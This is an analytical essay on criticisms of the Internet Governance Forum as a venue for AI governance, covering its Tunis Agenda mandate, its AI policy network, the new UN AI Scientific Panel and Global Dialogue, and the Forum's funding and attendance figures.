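# Criticisms of the Internet Governance Forum as a venue for AI governance

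## What the Internet Governance Forum is and how it took up AI

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is a yearly United Nations meeting about public policy for the internet. It is open to governments, companies, civil society groups, academics and the engineers who keep the networks running. UN documents call this arrangement "multistakeholder", in contrast to bodies where only states take part. Participants debate and publish summaries of their discussions, but they do not pass laws or negotiate treaties. The first meeting took place in Athens in 2006, and the twenty-first runs in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026.

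Artificial intelligence has become one of the Forum's main subjects, and critics think the Forum is the wrong place to govern it. They argue that the Forum only hosts discussions, that well-resourced participants dominate it, that it has too little money, and that the companies building the most capable AI models hardly take part. The strength of these complaints depends partly on what the Forum's founders meant it to do, which they set out in some detail.

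### The bargain of 2005

The IGF grew out of a dispute over who should run the internet. In the late 1990s, engineers, companies and other private parties built their own institutions to manage it, including ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates domain names. The UN then convened the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which met in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, describes the summit as initially a hostile reaction by governments to this self-rule. Some states wanted to regain sovereign control, but the United States, Europe, business and civil society groups resisted. A UN working group proposed an open discussion platform as a way forward but, according to *WSIS+20*, a commentary on the internet policy website CircleID, it left the role of governments unsettled.

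Delegates were still negotiating the internet chapter of the Tunis Agenda days before the summit adopted it on 18 November 2005. WSIS's *Final Report of Subcommittee A* records seven full sessions on the chapter between 13 and 15 November, with proposals from nine delegations and regional groups for one section alone.

The WSIS agreement offered something to each side. It recognised policy authority over internet issues as "the sovereign right of States" and promised "enhanced cooperation" among governments on an equal footing. It also acknowledged that the existing arrangements "have worked effectively" and invited the UN Secretary-General to convene a new forum for dialogue among all the parties. The forum started within a year, while working groups on enhanced cooperation met for years and produced, by CircleID's count, only two controversial reports.

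Paragraph 72 of the Tunis Agenda is the IGF's mandate. It lists twelve functions, and most of them are kinds of conversation. Under it the Forum is to:

- discuss public policy on the internet, including critical resources and issues that fall within no existing body's scope;
- connect the bodies whose policies overlap, and work with intergovernmental organisations on matters in their charge;
- spread information and good practice;
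- advise on faster and cheaper access in the developing world, and help developing countries build expertise and take part in internet governance;
- assess how far internet governance lives up to the summit's principles;
- help find solutions to problems arising from the internet's use and misuse;
- publish its proceedings.

The remaining function, item (g), goes further. Under it, the Forum is to identify emerging issues, bring them to the attention of the relevant bodies and the public, "and, where appropriate, make recommendations". The text therefore does not bar the IGF from making recommendations. However, in its paragraphs on the Forum, WSIS did not specify who would adopt a recommendation, by what majority, or when one would be appropriate.

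Paragraph 77 sets the limits. The IGF has no oversight function, replaces no existing institution and takes no part in the technical operation of the internet. It is to be a "neutral, non-duplicative and non-binding process". These limits allow recommendations, which nobody has to follow, but rule out binding outcomes, meaning decisions that those they address are legally obliged to follow. The forum probably could not have been created without these limits. The parties that had fought off intergovernmental control could accept a UN meeting on the internet because it would have no power over them.

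### How the Forum works

The most visible part of the IGF is its annual meeting, where participants organise most of the sessions themselves. The IGF (2022) counted 5,120 participants from 170 countries and about 300 sessions at its meeting in Addis Ababa, and it expects more than 9,000 people in Nairobi. After the meeting, the IGF publishes the IGF Messages, a short summary of points by theme. In 2022, session organisers submitted their takeaways, the secretariat used them to write a draft, and the community commented on it before the final version appeared. Governments do not negotiate the wording, so the Messages are not binding on anyone.

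The Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG), whose members the UN Secretary-General appoints from all stakeholder groups, plans the Forum's programme. A secretariat in Geneva prepares the meetings, supports the MAG and coordinates work between meetings, according to Digital Watch's *IGF established*. The UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs administers the secretariat. Since 2022, a Leadership Panel of fifteen senior figures, also appointed by the Secretary-General, has advised on strategy and tried to raise the Forum's profile.

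Outside the annual meeting, more than 170 national and regional initiatives use the IGF's model and name but run independently. The IGF also has groups that work through the year. Dynamic coalitions are open groups that participants form around an issue such as child safety or disability access. Best practice forums collect practical experience. Policy networks each examine one policy problem in more depth, through consultations, expert discussions and written recommendations. AI got a standing place in the IGF through a policy network.

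### From Addis Ababa to Nairobi

IGF participants had been discussing AI for some years before 2022, mostly in connection with internet issues such as content moderation, disinformation and the transparency of algorithms. At the 2022 meeting in Addis Ababa, "advanced technologies, including AI" became one of the meeting's five overall themes. The organisers had matched the themes to the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that the UN Secretary-General had proposed and UN members adopted in September 2024.

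The IGF's policy network on AI is usually described as a response to a request in the Addis Ababa Messages, but the wording cited as that request is missing from the AI section of the published Messages (IGF, 2022). The IGF Policy Network on AI's *PNAI Policy Brief 2025* (2025) gives the usual account, citing the Messages as saying that the Forum could serve as "a platform for developing cooperation mechanisms" on AI and that a policy network might be considered. The original IGF proposal for the network attributes the same words to the *draft* Messages. The published AI section says, more cautiously, that global agreement on AI norms "cannot be achieved in one straightforward process".

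The idea came from a session in Addis Ababa and appeared in the draft Messages, but not in the AI section of the final version. The discrepancy is small, and the community was really interested in the idea, but the request that founded the network carries less weight than the network's own history suggests. Even the final Messages were, by their own description, only a "summary of points raised".

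The Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence (PNAI) started work in 2023. Anyone can join its mailing list and online meetings. Its proposers wanted it to become the "institutional home for global policy research, debate and recommendations" on AI policy, and to draw on frameworks from outside the Global North and the English language. They planned a report for 2023, followed in 2024 by shared principles and recommendations that would feed into the Global Digital Compact.

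In its first year, PNAI worked on how different countries' AI rules could fit together, AI in relation to gender and race, and AI and the environment. In 2024 it returned to how countries' rules could fit together and to environmental harm, and added legal liability and labour. Neither year's themes included testing the most capable models or the risk of catastrophe from them. In 2025 the network considered its own future and how the IGF could matter more in AI governance. Its mandate lasts one year, and the MAG has approved it again for 2026, alongside networks on cybersecurity, digital inclusion and open digital infrastructure.

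By 2026, AI had reached the title of the annual meeting. Kenya, the host, proposed "Governing the Future of Intelligence". According to the IGF (2026) summary of the June planning meeting, participants liked the ambition but asked for wording that would reinforce the Forum's focus on internet governance. The MAG preferred "Governing the Internet in the Age of Intelligence", and the final theme adds "Our Shared Responsibility". The revised wording keeps the internet as the thing to be governed and treats intelligence as the setting.

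The change of wording raises the question of how much of AI falls within the Forum's scope. The internet chapter of the Tunis Agenda does not mention AI. It defines internet governance as the shared principles, norms, rules, procedures and programmes "that shape the evolution and use of the Internet". An AI system that decides which posts people see fits that definition easily, but a company training a model in its own data centre fits it badly. According to CircleID's commentary, though, the definition is broad enough to be relevant to AI governance too. The mandate provides two stronger grounds for discussing AI, since it allows the Forum to take up emerging issues and to discuss issues that no existing body covers. The second ground became weaker in August 2025, when the UN created two bodies for AI.

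### Two new AI bodies and a permanent Forum

UN members agreed to create both bodies in the Global Digital Compact, and the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) set them up. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Panel reviews existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts and issues one summary report a year that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

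The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days for governments and "all relevant stakeholders", held alongside a larger UN event. It first took place in Geneva in July 2026 and moves to New York in 2027. Its agenda includes safe and trustworthy systems, human rights, open models and the compatibility of national rules. Two co-chairs write a summary each year. The co-chairs of the 2027 meeting must also hold consultations among governments and agree "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance.

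Both bodies deal only with non-military AI. The resolution does not mention the IGF, and it allows the UN General Assembly to reconsider both bodies when it reviews the Compact in the session that opens in 2027.

Four months later, the twenty-year review of the Tunis summit ended with the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), or WSIS+20 outcome document, which member states adopted by consensus on 17 December 2025. The main change for the IGF is in paragraph 99, which makes it "a permanent forum of the United Nations". The Forum had previously operated under temporary mandates, which the UN renewed in 2010 and 2015.

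The paragraphs that follow are mostly requests. Under paragraph 100, the Forum is to report its outcomes to relevant UN bodies, which are to take them into account. In paragraph 102, the UN General Assembly called for more work between meetings and more participation from developing countries in discussions of internet governance and "emerging technologies". In paragraph 103, it called for a stronger secretariat and invited the Secretary-General to propose a sustainable way to fund the Forum.

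Paragraph 101 was the hardest to agree on. According to CircleID's commentary, some governments wanted a governmental track inside the IGF with a mandate to negotiate recommendations. The Forum's supporters refused because an independent track would have changed its multistakeholder character. The dispute repeated the 2005 argument, this time inside the Forum. The compromise is a "dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders".

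The Internet Governance Project, which had wanted an independent IGF outside the UN system, thinks the dialogue could be useful if it works as intended. It also reports that supporters of a permanent IGF hope more governments will come, and that large technology companies will follow to get access to them. It leaves open whether either will happen.

Permanence did not bring new powers. The governments reaffirmed the Tunis Agenda, and with it the limits in paragraph 77.

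The outcome document also has a chapter on AI (paragraphs 84 to 87), just after three paragraphs on data governance (81 to 83). The data paragraphs point to the Compact and a separate UN working group. In the AI chapter, the UN General Assembly noted the Compact's approach to AI, encouraged training and wider access to computing power for developing countries, and asked a UN inter-agency group to map existing training programmes and report to the Global Dialogue. It also noted the work to set up the Scientific Panel and welcomed the Dialogue. The document made the IGF permanent but directed AI policy to other bodies. None of these seven paragraphs mentions the IGF, and the paragraphs on the IGF do not mention AI by name.

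### Four jobs a venue could do

"Governing AI" can mean several different jobs, and a forum may be good at one and useless at another. It might bring problems to light by giving people a place to raise harms and risks with those who could act. It might produce shared analysis, so that governments with different interests at least argue from the same facts. It might agree on norms, which are shared but non-binding statements of how states or companies should behave. Or it might make or enforce rules, which takes legal authority and some way to check compliance. On paper, the UN has divided these jobs as follows.

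| Job | IGF | Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Bring problems to light | Yes, an explicit function | Yes, at the Dialogue |
| Produce shared analysis | In part, by exchanging information and best practice | Yes, the Panel's main task |
| Agree norms | May make recommendations "where appropriate", but has no procedure for adopting them | Governments are to seek "common understandings" in 2027 |
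| Make or enforce rules | No | No |

The IGF's first job is to host open debate, which is what its supporters usually praise. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC, 2026), a civil society network that attends regularly, values the Forum as one of the few places where people from different regions and groups can argue openly about internet shutdowns, censorship and corporate accountability.

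Critics are correct that the IGF cannot compel an AI company to do anything, but neither can the bodies the UN designed specifically for AI. The IGF's founding text, the Tunis Agenda, leaves the most room for dispute over its role in norms. The text has allowed the IGF to make recommendations since 2005, so if the IGF has rarely done so, the Tunis Agenda is only part of the explanation.

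## The charge that the Forum only talks, and its influence on AI policy

The most familiar complaint about the IGF is that it is a talking shop. As an argument about AI, it runs like this:

1. A venue for AI governance must change what governments or AI developers do.
2. Only bodies that can take binding decisions change what governments or developers do.
3. The IGF cannot take binding decisions.
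4. Therefore the IGF is the wrong venue for AI governance.

The Tunis Agenda makes clear that the IGF cannot make binding decisions. Most of the dispute is about whether only decision-making bodies change behaviour, which is much less certain.

Critics who defend the whole argument about AI are hard to find, but Vittorio Bertola comes closest. Bertola belonged to the Working Group on Internet Governance (WGIG), the UN group that proposed the Forum in 2005, and spoke at a reunion of its members during the 2025 annual meeting. In the session transcript, IGF's *WGIG+20 Glancing Backward and Looking Forward* (2025), Bertola recalls the group's hope that bringing everyone together would solve the internet's economic and social problems. Bertola said it didn't, mainly because companies went on making money and "nobody could stop them", and concluded that governments need rules for global businesses.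 But these remarks were about internet companies in general, and while Bertola accepts much of the argument's reasoning, Bertola rejects its conclusion and wants the IGF to continue.

*A microphone is not a lever*, published by the trade outlet BTW Media, makes a more procedural version of the charge. It argues that speaking is "only the first event in any implementation chain", and that applause or a session summary gives nobody a specific task.

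### Can a body without power change anything?

WGIG is a good counterexample. It had no authority over anyone, yet Markus Kummer, who moderated the reunion, said that the Tunis Agenda's chapter on internet governance came "more or less" verbatim from the group's report. People at reunions tend to overstate their own achievements, but WGIG's working definition of internet governance and its proposal for a forum both appear in the text that governments adopted.

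The power to make decisions does not guarantee results either. The Internet Governance Project calls the Digital Solidarity Fund, a product of the 2005 summit agreement, an "abject failure" at expanding connectivity in Africa.

So the premise is false as it stands. But the summit had asked for WGIG's report, and delegates were about to negotiate a text on the same subject, an advantage the IGF usually lacks. It would be more defensible to say that a body without decision-making power needs a decision-maker who is waiting for its work. That is a stronger criticism of the IGF, because most of what the Forum produces has no particular recipient.

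Persuasion also has limits when a company profits from the conduct it is being asked to change. Participants in a June 2025 session of PNAI, the IGF's own policy network on AI, seem to have agreed. The session report by Nisar, Zunair and colleagues (2025), in *Global AI Governance*, concludes that trust must come from measures such as regulatory enforcement and redress, "not voluntary compliance". So the critics are right if governing AI means enforcing rules. A body that only talks might still be useful for the other jobs, which leaves the question of whether the IGF is.

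### Weak by design

Defenders often reply that the IGF is meant to lack power. Baher Esmat of ICANN told the reunion that this was "not a bug in the system" but a deliberate choice, which lets everyone take part on an equal footing. BTW Media's *Why the IGF was useful because it was powerless* explains that in a binding negotiation every phrase may create an obligation, so the parties guard their positions and keep their language vague. In a non-binding discussion, they are freer to find out that one of them uses "security" to mean network resilience and another uses it to mean national security.

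The other half of the defence is that the Forum prepares decisions made elsewhere. Cassa and Esterhuysen (2026), in *Beyond permanence*, call this a "probouleutic" role, after the council in ancient Athens that prepared the business on which the citizens' assembly voted. Concettina Cassa heads international affairs at Italy's digital agency, and Anriette Esterhuysen formerly chaired the MAG. Their paper draws on an April 2026 webinar in which governments, companies and civil society groups discussed what the IGF should do with its permanent status.

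The analogy is apt, but the Athenian assembly had to deal with what its council sent it, whereas no government or company has to deal with anything the IGF sends. The WSIS+20 outcome document helps a little by asking UN bodies to take the Forum's outcomes into account, but it does not ask the same of national regulators or AI developers.

Another, simpler reply is that the founders' choice of a weak forum explains its weak results but does not excuse them. A ministry with two AI officials and a small travel budget has to decide which meetings are worth attending, and whether the Forum is weak by accident or on purpose does not affect that decision.

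The IGF also doesn't always use the freedom that its lack of power is supposed to give it. Avri Doria, another WGIG member, recalled a time when participants could not even mention rights at the Forum. At the same session, Esterhuysen said it had taken years to get human rights and LGBTQ issues discussed, and asked whether the IGF was yet mature enough to debate whether big technology companies pay fair taxes. *Beyond permanence* urges the organisers to drop "platitudes" such as "Internet for all" and to take up taxation, militarisation and systemic surveillance. If people avoid hard subjects even where nothing they say can bind anyone, the Forum lacks power without getting the full benefit of open discussion.

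### The Global Dialogue has the same weakness

If the Forum is unsuitable for AI governance because it discusses issues without making decisions, then so is the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, a guide for civil society groups, describes the Dialogue as a discussion forum whose outputs are co-chairs' summaries and contributions to other UN processes.

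The Dialogue attracted senior people. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports that the first meeting, on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The co-chairs gave lower figures of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, according to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

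The results were modest. In an extract from their summary, UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs list four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI holds great promise, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and build the capacity to use it.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power and skills shape which countries benefit.
- Human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout the AI life cycle.
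- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Delegations would be unlikely to object to any of this, and it contains no specific request to a named government or company. Sara Speicher of WACC, an organisation that campaigns for communication rights, attended the meeting and wrote on CCRVoices that the two days were full of speeches, while dialogue "with those who hold power" seemed non-existent. Speicher then asked which forum, or combination of forums, would have real impact.

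The Dialogue does have a better route to a decision than the Forum. It receives a report from the Scientific Panel each year, the first of which warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI capabilities (IISD, 2026). Under the resolution that created the Dialogue, the "common understandings" that governments are to agree in 2027 will also go into that year's review of the Global Digital Compact. The Dialogue is thus in roughly the position WGIG was in, with negotiators due to take up the subject next. Its output so far is about as general as the IGF Messages.

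### What insiders say about the output

Some of the harshest criticism of the IGF's output comes from people who help run it. Cassa and Esterhuysen describe the Messages as "an overnight selection of extracts from submissions by workshop organisers" and call the process "not adequate". They accept that the Messages give the public a fair idea of what participants discussed, but their main objection is that the IGF decides what it has to offer only after the meeting is over. Without a question set in advance, an editor cannot turn hundreds of separate sessions into an answer overnight.

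Wout de Natris, who works on the IGF's dynamic coalition on internet standards and security, told the April webinar that few people know about the work the IGF produces between meetings and that this work rarely influences policy. David Souter, a specialist in technology and development who gave the keynote, asked how much the IGF affects thinking in major governments, the World Bank, the World Trade Organization or the boardrooms of leading technology companies.

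Cassa and Esterhuysen do not have an answer, because the IGF counts its participants but has measured little else consistently. Successive evaluations used different methods, and some read like "promotional material". Neither the MAG nor the Leadership Panel is clearly responsible for making sure anyone acts on the recommendations of past reviews. Cassa and Esterhuysen maintain that the IGF has an impact but lacks adequate means of tracking it. They may be right, but the IGF can't expect outsiders to assume that policymakers use its work when it has met for twenty years without finding out whether they do.

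### Proposals for more useful output

Jordan Carter, who works for the organisation that runs Australia's .au domain, wants the IGF to try making recommendations. Each year, people who opted in would work on one or two topics, with contributions from national and regional initiatives and the IGF's working groups. The MAG and secretariat would condense this work into a brief setting out the trade-offs, the policy options and, in some cases, specific recommendations. Carter suggested a trial session in 2026 on a single concrete issue, such as age limits for social media, explicitly linked to a later policy process.

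Craig Stanley-Adamson, the UK government's head of global internet governance, took a more cautious position than Carter. He called for clearer and more actionable outcomes, but not formal decisions or recommendations. He proposed linking the workshops to the final Messages, and the Messages to what the IGF reports to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development. The Tunis Agenda already allows the Forum to make recommendations, so Carter and the British government disagree about whether it should use that power.

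WGIG set a precedent that might suit both. Its members could not agree on who should oversee the internet, so they narrowed the proposals to four models and reported all four. Cassa and Esterhuysen similarly write that topic briefs need not claim consensus and might be most valuable for bringing different perspectives together. They also propose that the MAG commit to one or two policy issues for two or three years, tie each to a specific decision, and then ask the recipients whether they used the result. BTW Media proposes a stricter process. Each recommendation would specify the action requested and the body with the authority to take it, and the IGF would then record whether that body acknowledged the recommendation, explained its response and set a date for action.

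The IGF already has the concept of a help desk for newcomers. Carol Roach, the outgoing MAG chair, proposed that it could also support governments consulting the public on their AI strategies.

Most of these proposals would give the Forum's work a recipient, which it has lacked since WGIG. But once a text matters, participants have a reason to fight over its wording, and some of the candour that Esmat values will be lost. Briefs that set out options look like the best compromise, since a regulator could use one without the Forum having to vote on it.

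### The case for leaving the UN

The Internet Governance Project made a different complaint in a paper circulated at the June 2025 annual meeting in Norway. It called for an end to the whole WSIS process after twenty years of "repetitive meetings and outcome documents". It argued that private investment and commercial markets were mainly responsible for spreading digital technology, and that people in the process overestimated what multilateral institutions contributed. Ending WSIS would also have freed the IGF from the UN to operate alongside institutions such as ICANN.

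Many readers took this as an attack on multistakeholder governance. The Project replies that internet self-governance is older than WSIS and does not depend on it. In the Project's view, the IGF's problem is its attachment to governments, and giving it more authority inside the UN would make things worse.

The General Assembly instead made the Forum a permanent part of the UN in December 2025. The Project now wonders whether the Forum will carry a "multistakeholder virus" into the multilateral system or be absorbed by that system.

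Independence alone would not have answered the charge that the IGF only talks. ICANN has influence because it coordinates something everybody on the internet needs. An independent IGF would still coordinate nothing, and it would lose its formal channel to the UN bodies that now deal with AI. It might gain some useful freedom to discuss subjects that governments dislike, but it would need another way to get people in authority to listen.

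### Has the IGF influenced AI policy?

Three tests help to distinguish degrees of influence. Did anyone outside the IGF cite its work? Did the work change the text of a law, resolution or code? Did a government or company then behave differently? The last test matters most and is the hardest to pass, because citing work takes little effort and a changed text may change nothing in practice.

The IGF Policy Network on AI (PNAI) exists to produce policy recommendations on AI. It presented its first brief at the 2023 annual meeting in Kyoto and its second in Riyadh in 2024. The third, published in November 2025, has "Impact on Global AI Governance" in its subtitle. It lists the network's reports, sessions and submissions, but identifies no law, resolution or company policy that changed because of them, and no government or company that acted differently. The network was making the case for its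 own renewal, so it had good reason to include an example. The brief does not survey citations, so it does not show how often outsiders have cited the first two.

The 2025 brief was unlikely to affect how anyone builds or regulates AI because it is mainly about PNAI's own future. The network took sensible steps, but they were only preparations for having influence. An online survey about the network's future, open from June to September, received 24 responses, 20 of them from people already active in the IGF. Members also wrote standard talking points and began a list of international AI meetings where they could use them.

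PNAI's submission on the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue allows a stricter test, because it can be compared with the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

| PNAI's submission, February 2025 | Resolution 79/325, August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Three-year terms on the Panel, with a third of members rotating each year | Three-year terms, no annual rotation |
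| Open call, then selection by an independent multistakeholder committee | Open call, then the Secretary-General recommends and the General Assembly appoints |
| Two co-chairs chosen by the Panel, with regard to global diversity | Two co-chairs elected by the Panel, one from a developed and one from a developing country |
| Disclosure of conflicts of interest | Disclosure of conflicts of interest |
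| Annual reports and short briefs | One annual report, with thematic briefs as needed |
| Papers recommending a minimum framework for AI governance, and possibly chairs' summaries | Co-chairs' summaries, and "common understandings" in 2027 |
| Dialogue aligned with the IGF's annual meeting | Dialogue beside the AI for Good summit in 2026 and a UN science and technology forum in 2027 |
| Formal coordination between the Panel and the IGF | No provision |
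| Multistakeholder advisory committee for both bodies | No provision |

There is a fair amount of overlap, but it is weak evidence of influence. The United Nations' *Pacto Digital Global*, the Spanish-language page on the process, shows that written contributions were open from 1 to 21 February 2025 and that other organisations also sent proposals. Three-year terms and conflict-of-interest rules are standard for expert panels. PNAI took some of its other points, such as making different countries' AI rules compatible, from the Global Digital Compact, which governments had already adopted.

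The requests to give the IGF a role are more revealing, because their success would have been hard to attribute to coincidence. All of them failed, and the Dialogue stayed where a June draft from the United Nations (2025) had already placed it, alongside AI for Good and the science forum.

PNAI tried again that autumn, during the WSIS+20 review, offering to serve as a hub for AI research and training. Governments instead assigned a UN inter-agency group to map training programmes. Judged by the texts, the network made two clear attempts to secure a role and failed both times.

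The 2023 annual meeting in Kyoto is a more promising case. Japan hosted it while holding the G7 presidency and leading the Hiroshima AI Process, in which the G7 drew up guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Participants discussed the process in Kyoto in early October, and the G7 published both texts at the end of the month. Comments in Kyoto may have altered the drafts, but the timing fits equally well with Japan using a large UN meeting to present texts that were nearly finished. The question remains open without a comparison of the drafts from before and after the meeting.

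Part of PNAI's difficulty is its schedule. The 2025 brief calls for a permanent, year-round AI track to replace the one-year mandate. According to the IGF (2026), PNAI was renewed for 2026 after a review of more than 60 proposals, and MAG members broadly supported merging the best practice forums into the policy networks. Notes from a planning meeting on 8 July show that the secretariat was still preparing to recruit consultants (IGF, 2026). Substantive work was due to start in early August, a little over four months before the Nairobi meeting. The first Global Dialogue had ended the day before the planning meeting.

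## Money and unequal participation

Critics say the Forum has too little money to do serious work on AI, and that because it can fund so few participants, those who can pay their own way have the most say. The Forum's accounts support the first claim less than one might expect. The second is stronger, although the Forum's attendance figures need correcting before anyone can rely on them.

### Where the money comes from and where it goes

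The secretariat depends on voluntary contributions to the IGF Trust Fund, which the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) administers outside the UN's regular budget. The United Nations' *Interim Statement of Income and Expenditure* (2026), which UN finance staff certified in March, reports that the fund received $2.52 million in 2025, with $2.42 million from donors and the rest from investments. The fund spent $1.90 million that year.

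| Spending in 2025 | US dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and other personnel | 1,170,062 | 61% |
| Travel | 377,097 | 20% |
| UN support costs | 219,023 | 12% |
| Grants | 92,546 | 5% |
| Everything else, net | 45,211 | 2% |
| Total | 1,903,939 | 100% |

The UN charges 13% of direct spending to administer the fund, and this charge came to more than twice the total of all the grants.

The accounts sort spending by type and have no separate line for PNAI. In 2025 PNAI held a webinar and a plenary session, ran a survey and formed two project teams, according to IGF (2025). This kind of work costs little, but the network depends on its members' spare time and on whatever consultants the secretariat can hire.

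The fund covers only part of the Forum's costs, because host governments pay for others that do not appear in the fund's accounts. The fund's general operating costs were $51,311, too little to rent a conference centre for the 3,435 people who attended the 2025 meeting, which Norway hosted in the town of Lillestrøm.

The IGF's donor table lists $2,156,212 in contributions for 2025, about $269,000 less than the accounts. The table's 2025 column adds up correctly, so the gap is not an arithmetic error. Late entries might explain it, since the IGF last updated the table in February, before the UN certified the accounts. A difference in scope might also explain it, since the IGF lists contributions to a "Global South fund" elsewhere. The certified total is safer to use, but the table is still a good guide to who pays.

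European donors provide most of the money contributed to the Internet Governance Forum. Finland and the European Commission have each given more than $2.6 million since 2006. European governments, Germany's development agency and the Commission provided 59% of the 2025 total in the table. The largest contribution that year, $500,000, came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a charity that manages donations for others. Companies giving under their own names provided less than 2%. The only African and Latin American governments in the table are Ethiopia and Mexico, which together gave about $167,000 in twenty years.

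### Why the fund has $3.4 million left over

The fund ended 2025 with $3.38 million unspent, enough for about 1.8 years at the 2025 rate of spending. The balance grew by roughly $690,000 during the year. These reserves make it hard to attribute the IGF's weak output to a lack of money.

The secretariat may still have good reason to limit its spending. If it had doubled its spending on staff, the fund would spend about $3.2 million a year, including the UN's 13% charge. If income stayed at its 2025 level, the balance would cover the shortfall for more than four years. But 2025 was the best year for contributions in the IGF's table. If donors went back to giving about $1.3 million a year, the average for 2021 to 2024, the money would run out in less than two years and the new staff would have to be let go.

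Contributions fell by 38% between 2021 and 2022, then doubled in 2023. ICANN gave $337,451 in 2017 and $30,000 in 2025. The Forum's ten-year mandate also expired in 2025, and the fund's operating agreement, UN DESA's *United Nations Funds-in-Trust Project Document*, was due to end on 31 December that year. It would have been unwise to spend the reserve on new posts without knowing whether the Forum would still exist in January 2026.

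UN rules on spending and hiring may be a third constraint, but the evidence for this is weaker. The 13% charge makes everything more expensive, but it does not stop anyone from spending the rest. Slow UN hiring might explain why the secretariat, which started the year with more than $3 million, had still not recruited consultants for the policy networks by July 2026. However, the MAG only settled the networks' scope at its meeting in late June, so its timetable explains at least part of the delay. Donors may also have reserved some of the money for particular purposes.

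Unpredictable income is therefore the most convincing explanation for the surplus. The Forum has enough money for what it does now, but the amount would become a problem if it tried to do much more, such as commissioning its own AI research or paying for several hundred people to travel.

### The promise of stable funding

The WSIS+20 outcome document requested a funding proposal from the Secretary-General. According to the IGF Secretariat's *IGF 2025 Progress Report* (2026), the proposal was due at the General Assembly's eightieth session, which ended in September 2026. The IGF's finance page lists no such proposal, and it marks the project document for the fund's new phase "To be provided".

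UN DESA's *Internet Governance Forum Expert Group Meeting* (2026) records that participants in the April 2026 meeting expected only partial support from the regular budget. They expected voluntary contributions to still pay for most of the staffing, premises and activities.

The UN's regular budget is itself shrinking and short of cash. Member states approved $3.45 billion for 2026, about 7% less than in 2025 (Global Issues, *General Assembly approves $3.45 billion UN regular budget for 2026*, 2025). In October the Secretary-General proposed cutting another $40.8 million in 2027 (Global Issues, *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says*, 2026). The UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, warned in July that the regular budget would have no cash beyond August unless member states paid more of what they owed (Xinhua, *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix*, 2026).

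Such cuts can also affect participation. In CircleID's *The First Casualty*, Muhammad Shabbir describes how the UN's Geneva office moved early in 2026 to withdraw captioning and International Sign interpretation from sessions of two human rights bodies, including the committee that monitors the rights of persons with disabilities. The UN restored the money after public complaints, 20 days before the sessions were due to start. An IGF that relied on the UN's regular budget could face similar decisions.

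For now, a few large donors are filling the gap. *Internet Governance*, Ermert's article for the German technology site Heise, reported that Germany's digital minister brought a contribution of one million euros to the December 2025 summit. The donor table lists it as $1,165,100 for 2026, almost exactly what the fund spent on staff in 2025. ICANN then approved a contribution of $1 million, according to CADE's *ICANN commits US$1 million to support long-term future of Internet Governance Forum*. Together the two gifts exceed the fund's total spending in 2025. Funding remains unpredictable, however, because ICANN's contribution is explicitly a single payment and the table lists nothing from Germany after 2026.

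The UK is less critical of this funding arrangement than most. Craig Stanley-Adamson of the UK government said at the April webinar on the Forum's future that voluntary contributions were part of the IGF's past success, but also wanted companies to do more. Cassa and Esterhuysen report that Mona Gaballa of the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, called at the same event for more predictable, long-term funding mechanisms.

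The best argument for the British position is the UN's reliance on the United States, which is the largest contributor to UN budgets and also owes the most. Tying the Forum's survival to those budgets would make it depend partly on a government that, according to Ermert, would prefer the UN to stay out of digital policy altogether. Britain's own donations, however, illustrate the case against voluntary funding. The donor table lists $282,162 from the UK in 2020, $27,366 in 2021, nothing in 2022 or 2023, $31,090 in 2024 and nothing in 2025.

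The Forum would probably do better with a modest guaranteed sum for a core staff, topped up by donors who commit for several years, than with either source alone. The April expert meeting recommended a mixture of this kind, though such funding would not settle who gets to use the Forum.

### Who turns up

A meeting can be open in three senses: its rules may let anyone in, people from everywhere may come, and those who come may have a fair say in what it discusses. The IGF does well on the rules. For example, all stakeholder groups can propose sessions for the programme. Attendance is harder to judge, partly because the IGF published two sets of figures for 2025 on the same page.

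| Share of participants | Riyadh 2024 | Lillestrøm 2025, charts | Lillestrøm 2025, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 16% | 50% | 63% |
| Asia-Pacific | 50% | 16% | 11% |
| Africa | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 2% | 9% | 6% |
| Eastern Europe | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Governments | 48% | 27% | 35% |
| Civil society | 12% | 32% | 34% |
| Private sector | 25% | 19% | 14% |
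| Technical community | 7% | 15% | 10% |

"Western Europe and others" is a UN grouping that includes the United States, Canada and Australia. The IGF's text gives the group's 2025 share as 63%, while the chart shows 50%. The charts are more credible because they, unlike the text, fit the changes from 2024 reported on the same page. For instance, the page reports that the share from governments fell by 21 points and the share from Asia-Pacific by 34, which matches the difference between the charts and the IGF's figures for the 2024 meeting in Riyadh.

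The regional mix of participants depends heavily on the host, so the figures from Lillestrøm alone are not proof of Western dominance. According to the charts, half the participants in Lillestrøm came from the Western group. In Riyadh six months earlier, half came from Asia-Pacific, the UN group to which Saudi Arabia belongs, and only 16% from the Western group. Civil society's share almost tripled between Riyadh and Lillestrøm. The share of first-time participants fell from 64% to 36%, which suggests that many of those in Riyadh were local people trying the Forum once.

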